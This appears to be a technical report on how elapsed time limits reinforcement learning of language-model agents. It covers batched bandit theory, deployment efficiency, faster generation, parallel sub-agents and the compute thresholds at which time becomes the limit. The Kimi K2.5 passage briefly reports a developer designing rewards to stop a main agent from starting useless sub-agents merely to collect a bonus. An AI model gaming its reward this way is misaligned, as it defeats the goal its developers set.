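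Training on the same episodes more than once is riskier than splitting them across several updates. According to Cheng and colleagues, repeated updates on the same data lead to overfitting and change the policy too quickly. With either method, a task with no successes in the round contributes nothing to any of the updates, and the developer has to wait for the next round to see whether the updated model can solve it.

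## How few rounds of data collection can suffice in theory?

When a learner is choosing among known options, four or five rounds of data collection can work nearly as well as updating the strategy after every trial, even over a million trials. Tasks with many decisions in a row can need far more rounds, because the learner may have to master the early decisions before it can collect any data on the later ones. In the worst case, the number of rounds grows almost in proportion to the number of decisions per episode, and running more episodes in parallel barely reduces it.

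### Choosing between two options

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options whose average rewards it doesn't know. Its regret is the total reward it loses compared with always picking the best option. In the batched version, the learner sees results only at the end of each round, so it has to plan each round in advance.

*Batched bandit problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2015) analyzes how much performance is lost by limiting the number of rounds when there are two options. The work was motivated by clinical trials, where it can take months to see whether a treatment worked. The learner tries both options equally often until one is clearly better, then uses only that one. If neither is clearly better by the last round, it picks the one with the higher average so far.

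Suppose a hospital has n patients, two treatments and time for two rounds, with t₁ patients in the first round. If one treatment is much better, half of the first-round patients get the worse one, which loses up to about t₁ successes (ignoring constant factors). If the success rates differ by only about 1/√t₁, the first round is too small to tell the treatments apart. The hospital may then give the worse one to everyone else, losing about n/√t₁ successes. The two losses are equal when t₁ = n^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million patients.

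With a third round, the hospital can start with a smaller trial and settle close cases in the second. Setting the three possible losses equal, t₁ = t₂/√t₁ = n/√t₂, gives t₁ = n^(4/7), or about 2,700. For m rounds, the worst-case regret is about

n^(1 / (2 − 2^(1−m)))

The table applies this to a million patients, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Rounds | Patients treated by each review of the results | Worst-case regret |
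|---|---|---|
| 1 | no review | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2,700; 139,000 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 1,600; 63,000; 398,000 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 1,250; 44,000; 263,000; 640,000 | 1,250 |
| Review after every patient | – | 1,000 |

With a review after every patient, the exponent is 1/2. Each extra round roughly halves the amount by which the exponent exceeds 1/2, so the number of rounds needed for n patients grows only as log log n, or about four rounds for a million patients and five for a trillion.

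Gao, Han and colleagues extended the result to any number of options in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019). Their learner tries all remaining options equally often and drops the clearly worse ones after each round. They also proved that about log log n rounds are necessary, even if the learner can set each round's length after seeing earlier results. Meeting a stricter standard, which requires much lower regret when one option is clearly the best, takes about log n rounds, or 14 for a million trials.

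The difference matters when results are slow. Perchet and colleagues give the example of a health study that measures results after six months. The study would take 18 months with their schedule, but up to 28 years (56 rounds) with UCB2, an older method that revises its choices more often. UCB2 usually had lower regret in their simulations, but in one set with 10,000 to 40,000 trials, their schedule did better with five rounds than UCB2 did with about 50.

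Five rounds of an eight-hour task take 40 hours, so a developer who only had to choose among a few known strategies would hardly notice the limit on serial time. To learn a whole task the same way, a learner would have to treat every complete policy as an option, and regret grows with the square root of the number of options. Even a task with ten decisions, ten possible situations at each decision and two actions to choose from has 2^100 policies, or about 10^30.

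### Counting policy changes in longer tasks

Theorists therefore analyse long tasks decision by decision. Suppose an episode has H decisions, and at each one the learner faces one of S possible situations and can take one of A actions. Let E be the total number of episodes.

Bai, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost*, introduced a policy-change count for this kind of problem. Their algorithm keeps its choice in each situation fixed for longer and longer stretches. They count every situation in which the chosen action changes, so one new policy can add many to the total. Qiao, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with loglog(T) Switching Cost*, count each new policy once. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning*, count rounds whose lengths the learner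 fixes before it starts.

*Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) counts deployments, each of which collects a large set of B episodes with one policy. It uses d numerical features in place of a list of situations, and assumes that the rewards and the probabilities of the next situation are linear in those features.

| Source | What it counts | Enough | Necessary in the worst case |
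|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Changes of action in a situation | H³ · S · A · log(E/A) | H · S · A |
| Qiao and colleagues | New policies | H · S · A · log log(E · H) | H · S · A · log log(E · H) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Rounds | H + log log E | H / log_A(E) + log log E |
| Huang and colleagues, no randomness in the policy | Deployments | d · H | d · H |
| Huang and colleagues, any policy | Deployments | H | H / log_d(B · H) |

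These bounds leave out constant factors, and the first three rows apply to learners that also keep their regret low. The log log terms hardly matter, since even the number of atoms in the observable universe has a log log of only about 5.2, as Qiao and colleagues point out. Every bound also grows with H, the number of decisions per episode, and that growth matters more.

Rounds and deployments are a better guide to serial time than the number of new policies, which can be much larger than the number of rounds. Bai, Qiao and their colleagues study policies that always take the same action in the same situation, so trying every action takes many policies. But a learner can choose many such policies in advance and run them all before looking at any results, which is why Qiao and colleagues' improved algorithm needs only about H + log log(E · H) rounds. A language model chooses its tokens at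 random, so a single version of it already tries many different actions.

Bai and colleagues also calculated how much parallel episodes help. If P machines each run one episode at a time and share their results after every episode, the better of their two algorithms comes within ε of the best possible total reward after about

H³ · S · A + H⁴ · S · A / (ε² · P)

episodes on each machine. More machines shrink the second term but not the first. The first term is specific to this algorithm, though. With enough machines to run each round all at once, the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues would need only about H + log log E episodes one after another.

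### Why later decisions have to wait

Suppose a task has 60 decisions, each with ten options, only one of which lets the agent continue. If an agent that knows nothing makes a million attempts by guessing in the first round, about one gets the first six decisions right, and the agent learns almost nothing about the rest. In the second round it can repeat those six and guess the next six. At this rate it needs ten rounds to learn all 60.

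With a billion episodes per round, the learner gets about nine decisions further each round and still needs seven rounds. Collecting a thousand times as many episodes per round saves only three rounds.

Huang and colleagues prove that on some tasks, every learner must follow this pattern. Each deployment extends what the learner knows by only about log_d(B · H) decisions, which gives the lower bound in the last row of the table. They compare this to a multi-stage medical treatment, where patients may drop out if an early stage doesn't work, leaving too little data on the later ones. Similarly, in the video game Breakout, a player can't practise with most of the bricks gone until it is good enough to remove them.

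There are two ways around the bound. One is to make the number of episodes grow exponentially with the length of the task, which is infeasible (10^60 attempts in the example). The other is to start episodes in a wide enough range of situations, including ones that normally arise late in the task. Huang and colleagues note that this may reduce the number of deployments. A developer who could save an agent's sandbox halfway through a task and start new episodes from there might therefore need fewer deployments, at least for the situations already saved.

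Rounds that explore early decisions can also be shorter. In the 60-decision example, suppose that a full episode takes eight hours and that the agent can see its progress during it. The first round can stop after six decisions, or 48 minutes, the second after twelve, or 96 minutes, and so on. The ten rounds then take 44 hours instead of 80. If episodes are graded only at the end, every round takes the full eight hours, and the grade doesn't show which early decisions were right.

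### What the theorems assume

None of these bounds guarantees that a few rounds would be enough for a language model. The algorithms of Qiao, Zhang and their colleagues work with a list of possible situations, but for a language model agent, each distinct history of text read and written is a new situation. The linear version avoids the list only by assuming that d known features capture everything that matters. In a related linear setting, *Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that the number of rounds must grow at least as fast as log log d to keep the number of samples manageable, so two or three rounds are not always enough.

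The algorithms also plan their exploration by identifying situations that are too rare in the data and choosing policies to reach them, whereas GRPO samples from the current model. This planning can take a lot of computation. Qiao and colleagues' algorithm has to go through every policy it has not yet ruled out, and even a tiny problem may have 10^30 of them. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm avoids this search in problems with few enough situations.

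The number of episodes per round can also be enormous. For deterministic policies, Huang and colleagues' proof allows fewer deployments if each has more episodes. With H = d = 10 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, about 200 deployments would need 10^19 episodes each, and about 600 would need 10^11 each. By comparison, DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 5.3 million episodes in its whole run. A real learner might need far fewer episodes than the proof requires.

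The lower bounds also describe the hardest possible task for a learner that starts with no useful knowledge, so they don't show that long tasks are out of reach. Hou and colleagues' coding agents wrote up to 128,000 tokens per episode. If each token were a choice among 100,000 options, Zhang and colleagues' lower bound, taken literally, would require more than 100,000 rounds in a run of 138,000 episodes, or nearly one round per episode. Yet those agents became clearly better at repairing software within about 1,000 updates.

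A trained language model, by contrast, already writes sensible text and usable code, so most of the decisions in an episode are not guesses. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), a survey of learning from fixed data, gives a more useful condition for the extreme case of a single round. It uses the ratio of how often the best policy takes a given action in a given situation to how often the policy that collected the data did so. The number of episodes needed grows in proportion to the largest such ratio.

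If a task has only one right solution and the model already finds it once in a thousand attempts, the ratio is about a thousand, and the model may learn a lot from one large round. If the model finds the solution only once in a billion attempts, several rounds that build on partial progress are likely to need far fewer attempts in total. How much a developer can achieve in 270 rounds therefore depends less on episode length than on how many steps the model can't yet do even occasionally, and on how many of those steps depend on one another.

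### Few large rounds in practice

Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "deployment efficiency" in *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization*. They tested their method on four simulated robots that had to learn to move, and it succeeded from scratch with 5 to 10 deployments of 100,000 or 200,000 time steps each. The usual methods needed hundreds to millions of deployments and often made little progress when limited to so few.

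Between deployments, the method trained several neural networks to predict how the robot's state would change, then trained the policy on their predictions. It kept the new policy close to the one that had collected the latest data, because the predictions become unreliable in situations unlike those in the data. The method reduced the number of deployments but not the amount of data needed, since a standard method that updated after every time step learned much more from the same number of steps.

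This is an early result from small networks and simple physics. An agent that works in a sandbox for eight hours would need a model that predicts the output of its programs and the verdict of the grader, which is much harder to learn. Huang and colleagues also stress that success with 5 to 10 deployments doesn't mean the number needed stays constant as tasks get longer.

Language models can learn from large rounds of data without such predictions. In expert iteration, the model attempts many tasks, and the developer trains it to imitate the successful attempts before the next round. In repeated preference tuning, people or a separate model compare pairs of the model's responses, the developer trains the model to make the preferred kind more likely, and the tuned model produces new pairs. Both methods can make many policy updates on each round of data.

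Like GRPO, expert iteration gets no training signal from a task when every attempt fails, so its gains should level off once only tasks the model never solves remain. Preference tuning can still use two failed attempts if the judge can tell which came closer to succeeding. On a task with several stages, this could produce partial progress for later rounds to build on, although an unfinished eight-hour project is difficult to judge.

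Very few rounds can be enough when a model already solves the tasks some of the time, as in Li and colleagues' mathematics run, which used six updates.

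## How much can an episode's running time be cut?

Published methods make token generation in reinforcement learning roughly 1.5 to 2 times as fast. In an eight-hour episode with five hours of generation and three hours of tool use, doubling the generation speed saves two and a half hours. Saving much more requires shortening the waits for tools or dividing the task among agents that work in parallel.

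### The parts of an episode

An episode's duration is the sum of four kinds of time along its longest chain of dependent steps:

L = generation + tools + queueing + grading

Generation is the time the model takes to read new input and write tokens. Tool time includes starting the sandbox and running commands in it. Queueing is the time an episode spends waiting for a busy chip, sandbox or grader. (A finished episode may also wait for the trainer, but that comes after L.)

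The split between generation and sandbox time varies widely. In the trouble-free software engineering updates that Gao and colleagues timed, generation took about 70% of the time outside the optimiser's step. When sandboxes failed, starting them took 78% of the time spent collecting episodes. Such failures occurred in about one in ten production updates.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter research agent with contexts (all the text the model has in view) of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Tool time grew roughly in proportion to episode length, but generation time grew faster because the chip has to read the stored results for all earlier text each time it writes a token. At 128,000 tokens, generation took most of the episode's time. Faster generation therefore helps more when episodes are long because the model reads and writes a lot than when they are long because they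 run slow programs.

Amdahl's law gives the overall gain. If a fraction f of the episode becomes s times as fast, the whole episode becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

times as fast. In the eight-hour example f is 5/8, so tenfold faster generation makes the episode about 2.3 times as fast and cuts it to 3.5 hours.

| Generation speed | Episode length | Feedback cycles in 90 days | Cycles if tools also took half as long |
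|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 8 hours | 270 | 332 |
| 2 times | 5.5 hours | 393 | 540 |
| 4 times | 4.25 hours | 508 | 785 |
| 10 times | 3.5 hours | 617 | 1,080 |
| Unlimited | 3 hours | 720 | 1,440 |

Once generation is ten times as fast, making it instantaneous would add only 103 cycles, while halving the tool time would add 463.

### Fewer episodes per chip

To write a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory. It can use a single read to write the next token of many responses at once. This reduces the chip time per token, but each response advances more slowly because every step involves more work.

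*TAILROLL* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) found that a response sharing its chips with 255 others advanced half as fast as one running alone. Running a response alone therefore doubles its speed but uses 128 times as much chip time per token. The table estimates the values between these two measurements by assuming that the time per step rises linearly with the number of responses.

| Responses sharing the chips | Speed of each response | Chip time per token |
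|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 | 1 |
| 128 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 64 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 16 | 1.9 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 128 |

On this curve, most of the extra speed takes fairly little extra chip time. A developer could make each response 1.6 times as fast for 2.5 times the chip time, but going from 1.9 to 2 times as fast multiplies the chip time by another 15. With very long contexts, the gain from having fewer responses share a chip should be larger, because each response adds more stored text for the chip to read.

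Synchronous training gets some of this speed automatically, because few responses remain on each chip as a batch nears its end. *BatchGen* spreads the last unfinished responses over idle GPUs, and also computes with less precise 8-bit numbers. Together these changes cut the time to generate a batch by only 5–10%. The lower precision can alter the token probabilities slightly, which makes the data a little off-policy.

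Assigning responses to chips better at the start doesn't help much. Gholipour and colleagues tried a scheduler that had every response's length in advance, and its running time was within 0.2% of the ordinary scheduler's, because the longest response set the time in every workload. Their own scheduler moves other responses off the chips generating the longest one to speed it up.

### Speculative decoding

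Speculative decoding uses a small, fast model to guess the next few tokens. The large model checks all the guesses in one pass, which ideally takes about as long as generating a single token. The system keeps the guesses before the first one that fails a random test, then takes the next token from the large model. The test ensures that the output has the same probability distribution as sampling from the large model alone, so the method adds no off-policy error.

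In *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026) tested speculative decoding on mathematics problems, using 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models and 32 GPUs. The base model had no earlier reasoning training.

| | Base model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Generation time per update, ordinary | 100.0 seconds | 133.6 seconds |
| Generation time per update, speculative | 56.6 seconds | 87.0 seconds |
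| Speed-up of generation | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Speed-up of the whole update | 1.41 | 1.35 |

Accuracy on a mathematics competition rose in the same way with and without speculative decoding. The whole update sped up less than generation did because the optimiser's work took as long as before. If checking several tokens took no longer than writing one, Amdahl's law would allow a speed-up of about 1.9 for the whole update. The actual speed-up was smaller, mainly because of the time spent drafting and checking.

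This overhead also limits how many tokens the small model should guess at a time. When it guessed seven instead of three, the base model advanced by 5.06 tokens per check instead of 3.32, but the generation speed-up fell from 1.77× to 1.21×. For the reasoning model, guessing five or seven tokens was slower than not guessing at all. The speed-up also depends on the small model's training data. A version trained on ordinary chat sped up the reasoning model by 1.19×, compared with 1.53× for one trained on responses to similar mathematics problems.

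A system can also guess by copying phrases from earlier text, without a second model. In Iso and colleagues' tests, this made generation slower. *WAR* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a copying method for long agent episodes and reported 1.4 times the output when the chips were lightly loaded. Agents probably repeat more text than models solving mathematics problems, since they often reproduce file contents and commands. Under heavy load, guessing could help little, so Xu and colleagues relied on better scheduling instead.

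*BubbleSpec* (2026) also reports that small drafting models help less at the large batch sizes common in reinforcement learning. A developer who wants the full benefit therefore has to leave some chip capacity unused, which raises the price per token.

*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) reports about twice the generation speed and 1.7 times the overall training speed in large training runs for a scientific agent model, with a drafting model that kept learning as the policy changed. Iso and colleagues project a 2.5-fold overall speed-up for a 235-billion-parameter model on 2,048 GPUs, but that figure is from the most favourable setting in a simulation.

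Asynchronous training overlaps part of the generation time with model updates, so the measured speed-up there was smaller, at 1.24 times per update. But the number of feedback cycles depends on how long each episode takes. Generating 1.5 times faster would cut an eight-hour episode to 6.3 hours, and generating twice as fast would cut it to 5.5 hours.

### Chips with faster memory

Generating tokens depends heavily on reading memory, so a chip with more memory bandwidth can generate them faster even if it computes more slowly. Gao and colleagues compared six Nvidia H20 GPUs with two H800s that cost about the same in total. Together, the H20s had 3.6 times the memory bandwidth of the H800s but less than half the computing power.

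On mathematics tasks with few turns and long responses, the H20s took 49–79% as long as the H800s. On a navigation game with many short turns, the H800s were faster, taking as little as 53% of the H20s' time. The agent in the game spent more of its time reading a growing history, and a chip can process existing text in parallel.

Software agents also take many turns, so faster memory alone may not help them much. But the research agents of Yang, Wang and colleagues still spent most of their time writing at long contexts, so a developer would have to measure the balance for each kind of task. Some specialised chips keep the weights in very fast on-chip memory, but this memory is small, so a large model has to be spread over many chips.

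### Shorter contexts

At 50 tokens a second, five hours of generation produces 900,000 tokens, about seven times as many as in the longest episodes of Hou and colleagues' coding agents. An agent that writes this much usually has to drop or summarise part of its history, and doing so also speeds up generation.

In a method called RC3, Yang, Wang and colleagues divide each long episode into chunks. At the start of a new chunk, the agent keeps the original question, its first plan and its last few turns of reasoning, but none of the web pages and search results it has read, which made up more than 70% of the tokens. The agent keeps its full context only after training, when it is in use. They report about twice the training speed, with results nearly equal to those of training on full 128,000-token episodes.

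A possible problem is that the agent trains with one kind of context and works with another. Before training, Yang, Wang and colleagues tested how omitting older tool results affected agents' scores on a set of research questions. One agent's score rose from 72.0 to 73.5 and another's fell from 31.0 to 29.6, so neither depended much on the old text. A coding agent might depend on it more, because it may need the exact contents of a file it read hours earlier.

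*CompactionRL* (2026) instead trains the agent to write its own summary whenever the context is full, and reports consistent gains on long coding tasks. It is meant to let episodes continue past the context limit, so a developer might use it to run longer episodes rather than faster ones. With either method, the agent still takes its steps one at a time, and a slow tool takes as long as before.

### Parallel sub-agents

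An agent can shorten the chain itself by giving independent parts of a task to sub-agents that work at the same time. This reduces tool time as well as generation time. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, measures the length of the chain in critical steps:

critical steps = sum over all stages of (main agent's steps + steps of the slowest sub-agent in that stage)

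Suppose the main agent takes one step to start four sub-agents, which need 10, 12, 15 and 40 steps. The stage has 78 steps in total but 41 critical steps. Splitting the longest job into two halves of 20 steps would reduce the critical steps to 21. Adding a fifth sub-agent for another small job would save nothing.

Moonshot limited critical steps during training instead of total steps, so the main agent could do more work within the same limit by dividing it well among sub-agents. At first, the main agent tended to do everything itself, so Moonshot added a reward for starting sub-agents. Moonshot also rewarded sub-agents finishing their jobs, to keep the main agent from starting useless ones just to collect the first reward. It reduced both rewards to zero during training, leaving only the reward for the task.

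On WideSearch, a test of collecting many pieces of information from the web, the agents with helpers reached the same scores in a third to less than a quarter of the time. The higher the target score, the more time they saved. On its website, Kimi also claims to have cut running time by 80% in internal tests.

Moonshot reported these results itself, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that the company has not published enough detail for others to reproduce the training. WideSearch also suits the method unusually well because many of its searches don't depend on one another. In independent tests in *SwarmBench* (2026), Kimi K2.5 ran more sub-agents at once than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but didn't save more time.

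If six of the eight hours could be divided evenly among four sub-agents, the episode would take 3.5 hours, the same as with tenfold faster generation. If one of the four jobs took three hours, it would take five hours. Splitting the work doesn't reduce the total, and may increase it if sub-agents repeat each other's searches.

Moonshot also trained only the main agent and kept the sub-agents' weights fixed. Sub-agents can make mistakes even when the final answer is correct, so rewarding them all could reinforce those mistakes. The main agent therefore learned to divide a task, but the training didn't directly improve the sub-agents' work on each part.

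### Queueing and grading

Some waits come from how the system shares its machines. Gao and colleagues report that collecting episodes takes up to 21.3% longer if every agent in a batch must wait for the slowest tool call before any can take its next turn. Letting each episode proceed on its own removes that delay. They also moved grading by a language model to a cloud service that adds capacity when many episodes finish together, which halved the time needed to collect and score a batch.

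NVIDIA (2026), which offers software for managing these queues, points out that giving each chip the same number of requests doesn't give each the same amount of work. Attempts at the same task begin with the same instructions and files, so sending them to chips that have already processed that text avoids repeating the work, but sending too many to one chip creates another queue.

### Dropping slow episodes

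Starting extra episodes and dropping the slowest, as Lu and colleagues did, avoids rare long delays. If each episode has an independent 10% chance of taking more than eight hours, the chance that 16 episodes all finish within eight hours is 19%. If the developer starts 20 and keeps the first 16 to finish, the chance of having 16 within eight hours rises to 96%, but the developer has to start 25% more episodes.

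Gholipour and colleagues stop a response when enough other attempts at the same task have finished, and leave the unfinished text out of the update. This and moving responses between chips together cut generation time by 24–34%, with similar or higher rewards in runs of 300 updates. Most of their workloads had typical responses of a few hundred tokens or less, so the tests are weak evidence about long agent tasks. Chen and colleagues mention stopping attempts even earlier, when a length limit, a value model or a check of intermediate results suggests that they will fail.

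Cutting running time is risky because the slow attempts may be the good ones. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) trained an agent to write programs that solve prediction problems. With ordinary asynchronous training, the programs' average running time fell sharply. On one text-classification task, the agent settled on a simple statistical method that ran in less than a second, although slower programs scored higher.

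Their explanation is that an approach that takes time Δt and that the policy chooses with probability π produces about

π · T / Δt

results over a period T. Ten-minute attempts would then have 48 times as much influence as equally likely eight-hour ones. To compensate, they multiply each attempt's contribution to the update by its duration.

This formula holds only if the machines divide their time between the approaches in proportion to π. If each machine instead chooses a new approach whenever it finishes the last one, the two kinds of result become equally common in the long run, as with the mix of quick and slow tasks discussed earlier. Multiplying by duration would then give slow approaches too much weight.

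But quick results still arrive first, and the policy may learn to avoid slow approaches before their results come in. Time limits make this worse, because weighting can't correct for attempts that are cut off before they produce a result. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang's experiment is therefore good evidence of the bias, even if the formula doesn't fully explain it.

Sometimes a developer wants the agent to save time. Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, train for reward per unit of time, penalising each action for how long it takes. A slow program then has to improve the result enough to justify the wait. This method makes speed part of the goal, whereas dropping slow attempts favours speed without weighing it against what the developer loses.

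### Waits that are hard to shorten

Faster generation doesn't speed up processes outside the model. Developers can often replace a slow process with a faster substitute, but the agent then learns from the substitute instead of the real process.

| Cause of the wait | What can shorten it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling large programs | More processors, and reusing parts that haven't changed | Steps that depend on earlier ones |
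| Training a model as an experiment | More chips, smaller models or shorter runs | Training steps that must follow one another, and doubt about whether small results carry over |
| Laboratory work | Robots, parallel samples or simulation | Chemical reactions and the growth of cells |
| Live websites | Stored copies | Changes on the real site, and actions that need a real response |
| People's replies | A model that plays the user | The time real people take, and differences between them and the model |

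Model-training experiments are a particular problem because the agent may need the result of one before it can design the next. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang note that training a model for a hard problem can take days. If each episode contains one three-day experiment, a 90-day run allows at most 30 feedback cycles, even if generation is instantaneous.

Updating on unfinished episodes avoids waiting for the end but relies on estimates of how they will turn out. Those estimates may be good enough when an experiment's early results predict its final result well, but a drug test on cells that shows no effect until the third day provides little to base an estimate on before then.

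## When does time rather than compute set the limit?

Time sets the limit when a developer can run more episodes at once than training can use effectively. This happens at about 200 GPUs on cautious assumptions, but only at about 200,000 on optimistic ones. The range is wide because the measurements of tolerable staleness and useful batch size come from much shorter episodes.

### How many episodes fit on a cluster

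To write a token, a model needs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every active parameter. (Active parameters are the weights the model uses for that token, which in many large models are only a fraction of the total.) A model with P active parameters that writes v tokens a second therefore does 2Pv operations a second while it writes. If it spends a share d of the episode writing and the rest waiting for tools, its average is 2Pvd. A cluster that can do F useful operations a second can then run about

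C = F / (2Pvd)

episodes at once.

To first order, the number of episodes per feedback cycle doesn't depend on episode length. Each of the C places completes one episode per cycle, so a cycle produces about C episodes whether it lasts ten minutes or eight hours. Longer episodes do reduce the number of cycles in a run.

By Little's law, an asynchronous run with batches of B episodes and a lag of k updates keeps k · B episodes in progress. Suppose that k_max is the largest lag that does little harm and B_crit is the critical batch size. Time then becomes the limit roughly when

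C > k_max · B_crit

More chips help a good deal up to this point, but beyond it they only make the data too old or the batches larger than is useful.

A model with 10^11 active parameters that writes 50 tokens a second for half of each episode needs an average of 5 × 10^12 operations a second per episode. With a tolerated lag of 8 and a critical batch size of 1,000, the threshold is 8,000 episodes at once. These inputs and the two clusters in the table are illustrative. The last row uses McCandlish and colleagues' formula for how much a larger batch improves an update.

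| | Large cluster | Small cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Useful operations per second | 10^18 | 6.4 × 10^15 |
| Episodes at once | 200,000 | 1,280 |
| Batch size at a lag of 8 | 25,000 | 160 |
| What sets the limit | Time | Compute |
| Gain per update from twice as many chips | 2% | 76% |

With eight-hour episodes, each cluster has 270 feedback cycles in 90 days and can make about 2,160 updates. The large cluster uses 54 million episodes and the small one about 346,000.

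The large cluster would also gain more than the small one from faster writing. If the model wrote twice as fast, an eight-hour episode would take six hours, and the run would have 360 cycles. Each token would still need as much computation, so the total number of episodes would stay the same and each cycle would have a quarter fewer. On the large cluster, batches would still be far above the critical size, so the run would learn about 32% more by the same formula. On the small one, each update would be about 22% less useful, so the run would learn only about 4% more.

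The threshold shows which extra resource would help, but it doesn't show whether a run has enough cycles to learn its tasks. With ten-minute episodes, the large cluster would still be past the threshold, but it would have 12,960 cycles, and the developer might never notice the limit.

### How far to trust the estimate

Suppose each GPU does 2 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a tenth of the peak given for Nvidia's H100 at 8-bit precision in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024). The large cluster then has 5,000 GPUs and the small one has 32.

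The estimate of C leaves out several costs:

- The trainer needs chips as well. Learning from a token takes about three times as many operations as writing it, so if the trainer used its chips as efficiently as the generators, it would need three-quarters of the cluster. The large cluster could then run 50,000 episodes at once.
- Stored context takes up memory. If each token of context took 100 kilobytes, an episode with 100,000 tokens in view would need 10 gigabytes, and a GPU with 80 gigabytes could hold at most eight. With the best division of chips between generators and trainer, the large cluster could then run about 25,000 episodes at once.
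- Attention, the part of the model that compares each new token with all the earlier text, takes more work as the context grows. Through memory and attention, longer episodes can reduce the number that run at once after all.

These corrections all make compute more likely to be the limit, but after the first two, the large cluster would still be about three times over the threshold. The threshold is much less certain. The table combines lags and batch sizes from the experiments described earlier, using the uncorrected formula for C.

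| Tolerated lag | Critical batch size | Threshold (episodes at once) | GPUs needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 200 |
| 256 | 1,000 | 256,000 | 6,400 |
| 8 | 33,000 | 264,000 | 6,600 |
| 256 | 33,000 | 8.4 million | 211,000 |

Even the large cluster is short of compute in three of the four rows. The lag of 256 and the batch of 33,000 come from single-response mathematics problems and may not carry over to agents. However, the calculation treats updates on old and fresh data as equal. If older data require a smaller learning rate, as in the small Llama models, tolerating more lag helps less than the table implies.

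Most published agent runs are closer to the small cluster. Chen and colleagues had trouble starting 960 sandboxes at once, which is far below even the lowest threshold. Frontier developers have many more chips but rarely publish how many episodes they run at once.

### What spare compute can still buy

A developer past the threshold could, for example, use the extra chips to train a larger model instead of running more episodes of the same kind. The large cluster could train a model with 25 times as many active parameters (2.5 × 10^12) and still run 8,000 episodes at once. The larger model would probably solve more of the tasks at the start, and so need fewer rounds of learning. But unless the developer spread it over more chips, it would also generate text more slowly, which could lengthen the episodes.

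The developer could also train on more varied tasks. With 16 attempts at each task, a batch of 1,000 episodes covers about 60 tasks, while a batch of 25,000 covers about 1,560. Variety probably also raises the critical batch size, because different tasks push the model in different directions. The model would learn more things in the same 270 cycles, though it would not get more cycles for a single long task.

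A developer with spare chips can fit in more cycles by using them to make each episode faster. On the earlier estimate, using 2.5 times the chip time per token lets the model generate tokens 1.6 times as fast. If half of an eight-hour episode is spent generating tokens, this shortens the episode to six and a half hours and allows 332 cycles. A developer with 25 times as many chips as the threshold requires can easily supply the extra chip time.

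Finally, a developer could divide the chips among 25 runs with different settings and keep the best model. This helps with choices the developer can list in advance, but not with ideas that occur to someone only after seeing the first results.

### The latency limit in pretraining

Pretraining, the first stage of training on text, also has a serial limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate how large a pretraining run could get before it ran out of time. An update has to pass through the model's layers one after another, and the next update can't begin until it has finished. They put the shortest time for one matrix multiplication, including communication between GPUs, at about 9 microseconds. With 100 blocks of layers, each needing two multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back, an update takes at least

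4 × 100 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds

About 2 billion such updates fit in three months. If each update uses 4 million tokens, and the model needs 20 tokens of text per parameter, the largest model that can finish in time has about 4 × 10^14 parameters. Training it would take on the order of 10^31 operations. In 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected the largest runs to reach that scale in about seven years if they kept growing at the same rate. They warn that the estimate could be off by a factor of ten or a hundred.

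They expect a milder problem much sooner, at about 10^28 operations, when moving data between and within GPUs begins to slow training. Adding GPUs still speeds up a run at that stage, though each one helps less, until latency becomes the limit and adding more doesn't help at all.

An eight-hour episode lasts 8 million times as long as one of these 3.6-millisecond updates, so serial time can limit reinforcement learning at a far smaller scale than pretraining. Pretraining also doesn't have to wait for data, because the text already exists.

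In both cases, much depends on how large a useful batch can be. Doubling the batch size would halve the number of pretraining updates for a given amount of text, leaving time to train a model twice as large on twice as much text. The limit on computation therefore grows with the square of the batch size. In the most optimistic scenario that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider, the limit rises to 3 × 10^36 operations, and a run of that size would use more energy than the world does in a year. Their main estimate assumes that the critical batch size grows with only the sixth root of the computation used.

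### Arguments about elapsed time

Noam Brown, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, made a well-known version of the argument about time on the Latent Space podcast episode *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. Asked what would be the likely cause if the gains from letting models think longer stopped by 2030, he first mentioned cost, which rises as models go from thinking for three minutes to three hours, three days and three weeks. His second concern was elapsed time. If a model takes three weeks to respond, evaluating it takes at least three weeks, and researchers often need the result before they can choose the next experiment. He called this "the strongest case for long timelines".

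Brown was talking about research experiments, but long episodes also slow the rounds of learning within a training run. Suppose testing a new training method takes 100 synchronous rounds. With eight-hour episodes, each test takes 33 days, which leaves time for about eleven successive tests a year. With three-week episodes, a single test would take nearly six years. In practice, researchers would try new methods on shorter tasks first and hope the results carried over to longer ones.

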